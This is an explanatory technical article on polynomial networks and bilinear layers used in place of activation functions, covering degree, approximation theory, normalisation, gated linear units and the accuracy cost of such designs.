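# Polynomial networks and bilinear layers in place of activation functions: how they work and what accuracy they cost

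## What activation functions do, and why anyone would remove them

A neural network is a function with many constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most of its arithmetic is linear, meaning that it multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. Linear arithmetic alone can represent only straight-line relationships, so nearly every network also contains an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function applied separately to each number in a layer. A polynomial network has no activation function. It gets its nonlinearity by multiplying learned quantities together, which makes each layer a polynomial in its inputs.

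### Linear layers and activation functions

A linear layer takes a vector x, which is a list of numbers, and computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Stacking a second linear layer on the first gains nothing, because the two multiply out into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single linear layer with matrix W₂W₁. The same algebra collapses a hundred layers as easily as two.

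Linear layers alone cannot compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any linear function f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for exclusive or the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Stacking linear layers doesn't help, because their matrices multiply into a single matrix. An activation function between the layers prevents that. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the right answer in all four cases. So does x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which uses a product instead of an activation function.

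Three activation functions matter most for what follows:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x
- Swish(x) = x·σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant or a learned number

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU as a smoothed ReLU. GELU multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with x, while ReLU multiplies x by exactly 0 or 1. Swish works like GELU but uses a different factor, which depends on a parameter β. At β = 0, Swish is the linear function x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. None of the three is a polynomial, because ReLU has a corner at zero, GELU involves the normal distribution, and Swish has an exponential in a denominator.

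The choice of activation function makes a modest difference. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found Swish through an automated search over combinations of simple functions. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. They considered these gains significant because a year of tuning and enlarging one family of networks had added 1.3 points. Researchers have kept proposing alternatives, and *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists 400 activation functions.

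### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for language models and a common one for images. It represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a vector of d numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of similar layers, each with two main blocks.

Attention moves information between positions. Three linear projections turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. For each query, softmax exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Each position receives the average of the values, weighted by these numbers.

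The feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. A linear layer widens the vector from d numbers, usually to 4d, then an activation function is applied, and a second linear layer narrows the vector back to d. Balogh (2026) calculates in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that the MLP holds about two-thirds of the weights in each transformer layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most polynomial designs for language models replace the MLP.

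Residual connections add each block's input vector to its output, so the block computes a correction to that vector. Normalisation keeps the vector's entries in a workable range through dozens of layers. The usual form subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale.

Removing the activation function from the feed-forward layer therefore does not make a transformer linear, even if nothing replaces it, because attention still multiplies and exponentiates, and normalisation still divides. An activation-free network contains no elementwise activation function but may keep its normalisation. A fully polynomial network uses only additions and multiplications when it runs, so it also excludes division.

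### Loss and perplexity

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average, over a text, of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln p is 0 when the model gives that token a probability of 1, and 2.08 when it gives it a probability of one in eight. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 8. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it equals the loss.

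Papers on activation functions use all three measures. Small changes are easy to convert, since a rise of 0.01 in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%. Image classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy too, but papers mostly report their accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's top prediction is correct.

### One product, computed two ways

Suppose a network has to output the product of two inputs, u and v. A layer that can multiply does this exactly, with one multiplication, however large or small the inputs are. A bilinear layer computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It outputs uv when L picks out u, R picks out v, and D is 1.

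A ReLU network has to approximate. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how to do it efficiently, by reducing products to squares and squares to zigzags. One identity handles the first reduction:

uv = ((u + v)/2)² − ((u − v)/2)²

For the second, take the tent function g(z) = 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − ½) + 2·ReLU(z − 1). It climbs from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½ and comes back to 0 at z = 1. Feeding its output into another copy of g produces two tents, a third copy produces four, and so on. Write g_s for s copies in a row. The sum

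f_m(z) = z − g₁(z)/4 − g₂(z)/16 − … − g_m(z)/4ᵐ

is then exactly the curve z² with its arc replaced by 2ᵐ straight pieces. Between 0 and 1 it is never off by more than 1/4ᵐ⁺¹, so each further stage cuts the worst error to a quarter.

If u = 0.8 and v = 0.3, the exact product is 0.24. Half the sum is 0.55 and half the difference is 0.25. With two stages, f₂(0.55) = 0.55 − 0.9/4 − 0.2/16 = 0.3125 and f₂(0.25) = 0.0625, so the network outputs their difference, 0.25. With four stages it outputs 0.240625. The four-stage network uses 24 ReLUs for the tents and two more for the absolute value of u − v.

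For inputs between −M and M, *Neural Networks in Numerical Analysis and Approximation Theory* (2024) bounds the error of this two-square version by 2M²/4ᵐ⁺¹. With M = 1, an error below one in a million needs ten stages. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a width of at most five units for squaring, with only the depth growing. This depth is necessary to keep the number of units small. Yarotsky also proved that with a single hidden layer, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted error, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many units.

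The example favours multiplication, but a couple of dozen ReLUs is a small number in a network with thousands per layer. The construction shows how compactly a ReLU network could represent a product within the chosen range. Outside that range the ReLU version fails badly, because a function made of finitely many straight pieces grows more slowly than a product when both inputs grow. The construction doesn't show whether training would find those weights, or whether recognising a photograph requires many products. The advantage also reverses for functions with corners, such as max(0, x), which a ReLU computes exactly and no polynomial can.

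### Why remove them

One reason to remove activation functions is to analyse a network exactly from its weights. Consider a unit that computes (2a + b)(a − 3b). This expands to 2a² − 5ab − 3b², and the coefficient −5 describes how a and b interact for every input. ReLU(2a + b) has no such coefficient. The effect of b is 1 if 2a + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so what the weight does depends on the input, and in a layer of thousands of units each has its own condition. Researchers who try to explain trained networks have mostly worked around this by recording what the network computes on a dataset. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object that such records show which features are present but not how the weights construct them. They propose using bilinear layers instead, because this can be worked out directly from their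 weights.

Another motive is privacy. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. The schemes researchers usually consider for neural networks provide addition and multiplication, so any other operation, including ReLU's comparison with zero, needs a slow workaround. The distinction between activation-free and fully polynomial networks matters in practice here, because dividing by a standard deviation is also outside the basic operations.

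The remaining motive is curiosity about whether activation functions are necessary. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) built image models that use products in place of both the activation functions and the exponential in softmax. The models matched or beat comparable standard ones, and putting activation functions back made them worse. The new models also had a deeper, narrower layout and extra devices to stabilise training, so comparing them with standard models doesn't isolate the effect of removing activation functions. Putting the functions back is a cleaner test, but the researchers ran it only at their smallest model size, about 6 million parameters. The models also keep their normalisation, so they are activation-free but not fully polynomial.

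Balogh studied the question in language models by removing nonlinearity from networks that already had it. For each feed-forward layer tested in six trained models, Balogh fitted the best linear map from the layer's inputs to its outputs, replaced the layer with that map and measured how much worse the model performed. In Pythia-2.8B, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest increase in perplexity from replacing a layer was 1.9%. Replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%, or about 1.8 in loss. For most middle layers in GPT-2 Medium, the increase was under 3.5%. Trained networks therefore seem to rely on their activation functions much more in some layers than in others.

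These results support removing activation functions less strongly than they may appear to, because the measurements change one layer at a time while all the others stay nonlinear. Balogh also replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium together and trained the model further, which brought perplexity 10.2% below the original's. But further training with every layer intact lowered it by 14.8%, so in that comparison the linear layers still hurt performance. A scheme in which a small classifier helped decide where to use the linear map did better than both, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. None of these experiments tested a polynomial layer, which is still nonlinear but in a different way.

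### From Ivakhnenko's polynomials to the present designs

Networks that multiply their inputs together are older than most of the activation functions they might now replace. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, grew polynomial models layer by layer. Each element fitted a quadratic with six coefficients to a pair of inputs, and only the elements that best predicted held-out data fed the next layer. Each layer doubled the degree, the largest number of input factors multiplied together in any term, so a six-layer model of the British economy reached degree 64. Ivakhnenko reported an error of 2.71% for it, but on only three test points, which had also been used to select the elements. Shin and Ghosh (1991), in *The pi-sigma network*, used a single product of several learned weighted sums. The product then passes through an activation function, according to the formula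 in Mohamed, Wu and Liu (2017), *A Modified Higher-Order Feed Forward Neural Network with Smoothing Regularization*. Both designs avoided fitting a general polynomial, which for degree n and d inputs has on the order of dⁿ coefficients, or a billion per output for degree 3 and 1,000 inputs. Neither scaled well to high-dimensional signals, according to *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022). Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, trace the development from these designs to gated linear units and Π-nets. Gated linear units multiply two projections of the input but keep an activation function on one of them. Π-nets reach any chosen degree by building the coefficients from shared factors, so the number of weights grows only in proportion to the degree. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the activation function.

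## What a limit on degree does and does not limit

The degree of a polynomial network follows from its design. A bilinear layer computes quadratics whatever its weights are, and the designer of a Π-net chooses its degree. In a single layer, a low degree means that only a few inputs interact at a time. This is mostly untrue of a stack of layers, because each bilinear layer doubles the degree.

### Degree and interaction order

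The degree of a term is the number of input factors in it, counting repeats, and its interaction order is the number of different inputs. The terms x₁⁴, x₁³x₂ and x₁x₂x₃x₄ all have degree 4, but their orders are 1, 2 and 4. The degree and order of a whole polynomial are the highest degree and highest order among its terms.

A cap on degree also caps order, because the order cannot exceed the degree, but a cap on order does not limit the degree. Neither x₁¹⁰⁰ + x₂¹⁰⁰ nor ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has any interactions, yet the first has degree 100 and the second has no finite degree.

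Interaction order also depends on which variables are treated as inputs. If a layer receives u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂, then x₁² becomes (u² + 2uv + v²)/4, which has order 2 because of the uv term. The degree stays at 2, because no invertible linear change of inputs can alter it. Interaction order is informative when inputs have fixed meanings, as pixels or the columns of a medical table do, but less so inside a transformer, where learned linear maps have already mixed the entries of each vector.

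### Counting coefficients

A low degree still leaves room for a great many terms. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give the number of terms of degree exactly k in n inputs as the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, k). Treating the constant 1 as one more input gives C(n + k, k) for all degrees up to k. For 768 inputs, the vector length in the smallest GPT-2, the counts are:

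| Highest degree | Coefficients for one output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 769 |
| 2 | 296,065 |
| 3 | 76,088,705 |
| 4 | 14,685,120,065 |

The 296,065 terms up to degree 2 consist of one constant, 768 linear terms, 768 squares and 294,528 products of two different inputs. Of the 14.7 billion terms up to degree 4, about 14.4 billion are products of four different inputs.

No practical layer has a separate weight for each polynomial coefficient. A bilinear layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 internal products has about 7.1 million weights, while 768 unrestricted quadratics have about 227 million coefficients. The layer can therefore produce only some of the possible sets of quadratics. This restriction comes from the number of internal products (the layer's width), not from its degree.

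### Depth doubles the degree

If one bilinear layer computes y = x₁x₂ and z = x₃x₄, and the next computes yz, the result is x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has degree 4. Each layer doubles the maximum degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L, and twelve layers reach 4,096. With 768 inputs, ten layers are enough for a single term that contains every input, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Attention raises the degree faster than a bilinear layer, which has degree 2. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention layer without softmax that multiplies two sets of query–key scores. Each score is a product of two projected tokens, so the two scores together have degree 4, and multiplying by the value raises this to 5. Degrees multiply when layers follow one another, so a block with this attention and a bilinear layer has degree 10, and twelve such blocks have degree 10¹².

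A network of bilinear layers can therefore have interactions among more than two inputs, even though each layer only multiplies pairs of values.

A bilinear layer multiplies only pairs of its own inputs, whatever its width and weights. In the first layer of a plain stack, those are the network's inputs. The second layer's inputs are quadratic functions of the network's inputs, so a product of two of them can involve four of the original inputs, and even a two-layer network is not limited to pairwise interactions.

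The exclusive-or function shows that the higher-order terms can be essential. For inputs of 0 or 1, one layer with constant inputs can compute p = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and q = x₃ + x₄ − 2x₃x₄. The next layer can compute p + q − 2pq, which is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are 1. Its expansion includes the term −8x₁x₂x₃x₄. If the four inputs are independent fair coin flips, knowing only three of them gives no information about the result.

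A weaker version of the argument may still hold, since a trained network need not use all the degree it has. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained three bilinear layers to read house numbers in photographs. After they rewrote the network in a simpler equivalent form, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' coefficients. Those layers were therefore close to linear, and the network was closer to a quadratic than to the degree-8 polynomial its design allows. But this was one small model with about 85% accuracy, and the architecture does not guarantee its simplicity, which came from training.

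### How lower-degree terms survive

A bilinear layer without biases has only terms of degree 2. Stacking L of them gives terms of degree exactly 2^L, so twelve layers would produce only terms of degree 4,096. Dooms and colleagues consider this harmful because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree.

Their remedy is to attach a constant 1 to the input, which is the same as adding biases inside the product. The product then becomes

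(a₀ + a·x)(b₀ + b·x) = a₀b₀ + a₀(b·x) + b₀(a·x) + (a·x)(b·x)

and contains a constant, linear terms and quadratic terms. A layer can also pass the constant on by spending one of its products on 1 · 1, so later layers can keep lower-degree terms too.

Residual connections do part of the same work. With one input, let each layer add x² to x. Two such layers compute

(x + x²) + (x + x²)² = x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

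whereas two squaring layers without the residual connection give only x⁴. Every degree from 1 to 4 now appears, but there is no constant term. Without biases, the output for an all-zero input is always zero.

### Why the approximation theorems do not conflict

Two classical results can seem to disagree about whether polynomials can replace activation functions. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) credits Leshno and colleagues (1993) with showing that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, for a broad class of non-polynomial activation functions. In the version of the theorem that Kidger and Lyons (2019) give in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, a continuous activation function suffices for a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width if and only if it is not a polynomial. Yet by the Stone–Weierstrass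 theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy.

The two are compatible because only the Stone–Weierstrass theorem lets the degree grow. In a network with a single hidden layer of units that square their inputs, each unit produces a quadratic. Any sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, so widening the layer stops helping once it can produce all of them. The best quadratic approximation to |x| between −1 and 1 is x² + 1/8, which has a maximum error of 1/8, so no width can reduce the error below that. The same reasoning applies to a single bilinear layer. Two ReLUs, by contrast, compute |x| exactly. Adding a second squaring layer lets the network produce quartics, the best of which has a maximum error of about 0.068. More layers allow higher degrees and smaller errors.

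Kidger and Lyons proved that networks with n inputs, m outputs and width n + m + 2 can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region if they are deep enough. The activation function can be any polynomial that is not a straight line. The theorem sets no limit on the depth, and therefore none on the degree.

In their construction for squaring units, most units in each layer store the inputs and the partial results. A squaring unit can store a number approximately, because ((1 + hx)² − 1)/(2h) equals x + hx²/2, which approaches x as h shrinks. The remaining units multiply two numbers at a time, using the difference of two squares. The network builds each term of the desired polynomial by repeated multiplication and adds it to a running total.

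For one of the outputs the construction runs short of memory and needs division as well. It approximates 1/x, for x between 0 and 2, by the product

(1 + r)(1 + r²)(1 + r⁴)(1 + r⁸)…, where r = 1 − x

A polynomial can approximate division very well within a chosen range and be useless outside it. With four factors, the product is 1.99997 at x = 0.5, where 1/x is 2, but −21,845 at x = 3, where 1/x is 1/3.

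These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how many layers a task needs or whether training would find the weights. Kidger and Lyons chose not to work out how the required depth grows with accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite the Stone–Weierstrass theorem in support of their image models. The theorem removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't show that a network of the size they trained can classify images well. The evidence for that is their measured accuracy.

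### What deep polynomial networks can express

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives sharper results for networks of definite size that use squaring as the activation function. For inputs of 0 or 1, "and" is xy, "or" is x + y − xy, and "not" is 1 − x, so these networks can reproduce any logic circuit. A program that runs for T steps becomes a network whose depth is proportional to T log T and whose number of units is the square of its depth.

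Squaring networks can also approximate networks that use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), if the inputs and weights are bounded. The degree needed to approximate a sigmoid grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, and the number of layers needed to compute a polynomial grows roughly with the logarithm of its degree, so high precision adds few layers. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2013), in *An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks*, note that deep quadratic networks can compactly represent any function on a finite training set.

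This power weakens the guarantees about training. With a fixed number of layers, one can list every possible term and fit the coefficients with a linear model in time polynomial in the number of inputs. However, the exponent doubles with each layer, and for 768 inputs the list has 14.7 billion entries at degree 4. Livni and colleagues showed that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn every such network once depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is roughly the depth at which one term can contain all the inputs. This is a worst-case result, and the same paper gives similar ones for ReLU and sigmoid networks with only two layers, so the difficulty is not specific to polynomials.

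Kileel and colleagues asked more exactly which polynomials a given network can produce without any approximation error. They measured the dimension of the set of reachable functions, meaning the number of independent ways in which the function can vary as the weights change. For example, a network with two inputs, two squaring units and three outputs has 10 weights, while three quadratics in two inputs have 9 coefficients in total. The network still can't produce every set of three quadratics, because all three outputs are weighted sums of the same two squares, so at least one output is always a weighted sum of the other two. This constraint gives the reachable set dimension 8 rather than 9.

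Doubling the weights into a squaring unit and dividing the weights out of it by four leaves the function unchanged, so each squaring unit has one redundant weight. Subtracting these from the total number of weights gives an upper bound on the dimension of the set of functions the network can compute, but *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) notes that the true dimension can be lower. A network with three inputs, two squaring units and one output has 8 weights, so the bound is 8 − 2 = 6, but the dimension is 5. The bound is too high because identities such as u² + v² = ½(u + v)² + ½(u − v)² let different weights produce the same function.

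A network of very high degree can still be unable to produce many polynomials of that degree, because one narrow layer can restrict the whole network. Kileel and colleagues proved that if a hidden layer has 2n − 2 units or fewer, where n ≥ 2 is the number of inputs, then a sufficiently deep network can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of the polynomials of its degree, however wide its other layers are. For 768 inputs, the threshold is 1,534 units. Their networks have no biases or residual connections, so this figure does not carry over directly to a transformer.

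They also conjectured that the narrowest networks without this restriction have layer widths that rise and then fall, as many practical designs do. Dao and Rodriguez disproved this in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) with a squaring network of widths 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 and 1. It computes polynomials of degree 64 in two inputs, and narrowing any hidden layer by one unit confines it to a smaller set of polynomials. The conjecture holds for networks with up to three layers of weights. So even in this simple setting, neither the degree nor the number of weights determines what a network can produce.

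### Normalisation, softmax and squared ReLU

Many activation-free networks keep their normalisation, which is usually not polynomial. LayerNorm, the usual form, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For a vector with two entries a and b, the deviations from the mean are (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2, and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. The result is (1, −1) when a is larger and (−1, 1) when b is larger. LayerNorm can therefore compare two numbers, which no polynomial can do exactly. Practical versions add a small constant to the variance, which turns the jump at a = b into a steep slope. In a vector of 768 entries the effect is usually milder, because each entry has little influence on the shared divisor.

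Wang and colleagues say in one appendix that LayerNorm leaves the polynomial degree unchanged, and in another that it is not polynomial because its divisor depends on the input. The second description is correct, because the numerator keeps its degree but the quotient has no finite degree. The success of an activation-free network that keeps LayerNorm is therefore stronger evidence that elementwise activation functions are unnecessary than that polynomials are enough.

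RMSNorm, a simpler alternative, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. It combines neatly with a bilinear layer. One output of a bilinear layer without biases can take the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. With RMSNorm in front, the output becomes

d · xᵀQx / ‖x‖²

where d is the number of entries and ‖x‖² is the sum of their squares. The square root has disappeared, leaving a ratio of two quadratics. The layer is still an exact quadratic in the normalised vector, so an analysis of Q remains valid for that vector. It is no longer a quadratic in the vector that entered RMSNorm.

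BatchNorm avoids the problem once training ends. During training it uses means and variances computed from a batch of examples, but afterwards these are fixed, so dividing by them is the same as multiplying by a constant. Wang and colleagues used a variant of BatchNorm to build fully polynomial versions of their image models. Dooms and colleagues likewise divided by a single average size, which they absorbed into the neighbouring weights after training.

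Softmax attention is not polynomial because it uses an exponential and a division. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential with a fourth power, (s · q·k + 1)⁴, where q and k are a query and a key and s is a learned scale. Their standard attention models still divide by the sum of these values, so the layer computes a ratio of polynomials. Their fully polynomial version divides by a stored average instead. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues omit the division. A softmax that only turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities matters less, because the scores can still be polynomials and the softmax doesn't change which class scores highest.

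Squared ReLU, max(0, x)², equals x² for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each piece is a polynomial, but the whole function is not, because a polynomial that is zero for all negative numbers is zero everywhere. Two squared ReLUs can produce an exact square, since max(0, x)² + max(0, −x)² = x², and four can produce an exact product. A squared-ReLU network can therefore compute anything a squaring network can, with twice as many units. But the piece that applies depends on the input, so generally no single set of polynomial coefficients describes the network for every input.

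### Far from the training data

A polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit in at least some directions, and for a bilinear layer without biases the rate is exact. Multiplying the input by a multiplies both projections by a, so

f(ax) = a²f(x)

Doubling the input to a bilinear layer without biases quadruples the output. The layer also gives the same output for an input and its negative, f(−x) = f(x). *Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2018) notes that a ReLU instead satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any non-negative α. A ReLU network of any depth without biases therefore doubles its output when its input doubles.

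Multiplying the input to L stacked bilinear layers by a factor *a* multiplies the output by *a* raised to the power 2^L. With twelve layers, an input that is 1% larger produces an output about 5 × 10¹⁷ times as large. This amplification can make deep polynomial networks unstable in training.

A classifier can produce very large outputs and still choose the right class. If it consists only of bilinear layers without biases, scaling up the input multiplies all its class scores by the same positive factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. The probabilities become far more extreme, however, and a network that predicts a quantity such as a price would be badly wrong unless the true quantity grew at the same rate.

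Biases and residual connections change this because they mix terms of different degrees. Far enough from zero, the highest-degree terms usually dominate, even if they contributed little to the output on the training data. For example, 10x − x² is 25 at x = 5 but −200 at x = 20. Polynomial substitutes for ReLU have the same weakness, since they can be accurate only over a bounded interval.

Normalisation can prevent the growth. With RMSNorm in front of a bilinear layer without biases, multiplying the input by any nonzero number leaves the output unchanged, and the output cannot exceed d times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q. BatchNorm with fixed constants does not prevent the growth, because it rescales every input by the same amount, whatever its size. The fully polynomial networks that suit encrypted computation therefore need some other way to keep their values in range.

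## Gated linear units, multiplicative interactions and the bilinear layer

Bilinear layers and gated linear units, which are common in current language models, both multiply two quantities that depend on the input. Layers of this kind differ mainly in how many weights they use for the multiplication and in whether they keep an activation function.

### The general multiplicative interaction

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, consider a layer that has to combine two vectors, x and z. For example, x might describe a picture and z a question about it. The usual approach joins the vectors end to end and applies one matrix, so each output is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a weighted sum of the entries of z. A multiplicative interaction adds a term for every pair of entries:

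f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

Here U and V are matrices, b is a vector, and W is an array with three indices. Output k of the first term is the sum of zᵢWᵢⱼₖxⱼ over all i and j, so W holds one weight for each combination of an entry of z, an entry of x and an output. If z, x and the output each have 768 entries, W has about 453 million weights, which is why practical layers restrict it.

The pairwise terms let one vector, z, control what the layer does to the other, x. If z is a single number and A and B are matrices, the layer can compute zAx + (1 − z)Bx, which is Ax when z is 1 and Bx when z is 0. Without the pairwise terms, z could only add a term that doesn't depend on x.

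Grouping the terms differently gives f = (zᵀW + V)x + (zᵀU + b), where the first bracket is a matrix and the second a vector, both computed from z. This is a simple hypernetwork, a network that computes the weights of another network. If the matrix is diagonal, the first term multiplies each entry of x by its own number, giving a ⊙ x for some vector a computed from z. This is gating, although most gates also pass a through an activation function.

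Attention fits the formula less well because it applies a softmax, which the formula doesn't include, between two multiplications. The first produces the query–key score, a multiplicative interaction between two tokens with W restricted to the product of two smaller matrices. The second multiplies each value vector by a single number, which is an even more restricted form of gating.

### What Jayakumar and colleagues proved and measured

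Their theorem compares ordinary ReLU networks with networks that keep the ReLUs but replace each linear layer with a multiplicative one. The second kind can compute everything the first can, because setting the multiplicative weights W to zero gives back a linear layer. It can also compute x² exactly, which no ordinary ReLU network can, because the function such a network computes has finitely many pieces, all linear.

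The published proof makes a small mistake in that last step. It assumes that the output has a corner wherever a ReLU switches on, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has no corner. The conclusion still holds, though it is modest, as Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge, because adding a sufficiently strange activation function would also enlarge the set of functions. It also applies only when products are added to ReLUs. If products replace the ReLUs, neither kind of network contains the other, because only the ReLU network can compute |x| exactly.

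A small experiment measured how many parameters networks needed to learn simple functions of two vectors to a mean squared error of 0.1. For gating and dot products, the number seemed to grow exponentially with vector length in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but only quadratically in a multiplicative network. Sums were easier for the ReLU network. The exponential growth probably comes from training rather than from a limit on what ReLU networks can represent. The dot product of two vectors of length d is a weighted sum of 2d squares, and a single hidden layer can approximate each square separately, so the number of units it needs does not grow exponentially with d.

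The larger experiments added multiplicative layers to standard networks. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D game world, a multiplicative output layer brought an agent to a human-normalised score of 73%, equal to the best earlier method. In language modelling, multiplicative input and output layers were added to an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. They lowered its perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 36.7 to 30.3, a drop of about 0.19 in loss. The number of parameters also rose from 88 million to 110 million, so some of the gain may come from size. Both networks kept their other nonlinearities, so these results support adding multiplication but provide little evidence about removing activation functions.

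### Gated linear units

In a gated linear unit the same input supplies both factors. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, defined it as

(Wx + b) ⊙ σ(Vx + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Each entry of σ(Vx + c) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the matching entry of Wx + b passes through. Their networks were convolutional, so each projection read several neighbouring words at once.

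Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put the unit into the feed-forward layer of a transformer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. Without biases, every variant has the form D(φ(Lx) ⊙ Rx), where D is the matrix that narrows the result back to the model's vector length:

| Layer | φ(z) |
|---|---|
| GLU | σ(z) |
| ReGLU | max(0, z) |
| GEGLU | z·Φ(z) |
| SwiGLU | z·σ(βz), usually with β = 1 |
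| Bilinear | z |

Language-model code usually calls L, R and D the gate, up and down projections.

The last row is the bilinear layer, D(Lx ⊙ Rx), which Dauphin and colleagues had already tried and credited to Mnih and Hinton (2007). It is called bilinear because the product is linear in each factor separately, so doubling Lx while holding Rx fixed doubles the output. Because both factors come from the same x, the layer is quadratic in x.

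### From SwiGLU to a bilinear layer

The constant β in Swish connects SwiGLU to the bilinear layer. At β = 0, where the sigmoid is ½ and Swish is z/2, the layer becomes ½D(Lx ⊙ Rx). Halving D in a bilinear layer gives the same result. As β rises from zero, terms of higher degree come in:

z·σ(βz) = z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + …

With β = 1, a SwiGLU layer behaves almost like a bilinear layer when the gate values are small, because Swish(z) is then close to z/2. *Dead Directions* (2026) works this out for a single coordinate x that each of the three matrices multiplies by t. Near zero, the output is approximately ½t³x², with one factor of x from each branch and the ½ from the sigmoid. The approximation is close at z = 0.1, where Swish gives 0.0525 and z/2 is 0.05, but it fails for larger values. Swish gives 1.76 at z = 2 and −0.24 at z = −2, where z/2 is 1 and −1.

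Two SwiGLU units with opposite gates can exactly reproduce one bilinear unit, because Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z. The same is true of GEGLU and ReGLU. A SwiGLU layer of twice the width can therefore reproduce any bilinear layer, but no bilinear layer can reproduce SwiGLU. If a bilinear layer outperforms a SwiGLU layer twice as wide, the reason must lie in training or generalisation.

### Counting the weights

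A standard feed-forward layer with d inputs, d outputs and hidden width h has two matrices and 2dh weights, excluding biases. A gated or bilinear layer has three matrices and 3dh weights. To keep the total equal, researchers cut the hidden width by a third. Shazeer reduced it from 3,072 to 2,048 with d = 768, which gives 4,718,592 weights either way. The matrix multiplications also require the same amount of computation, and the elementwise product adds only 2,048 multiplications per token.

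With equal parameters, the gated layer therefore computes 2,048 products, while the ordinary layer applies 3,072 activation functions. If both layers have the same width instead, the gated layer has 50% more weights.

The bilinear layer is also a very economical version of the three-way array. With x in place of z, its array is

Wᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

where h runs over the products. Three matrices with 4.7 million weights stand in for 453 million separate ones.

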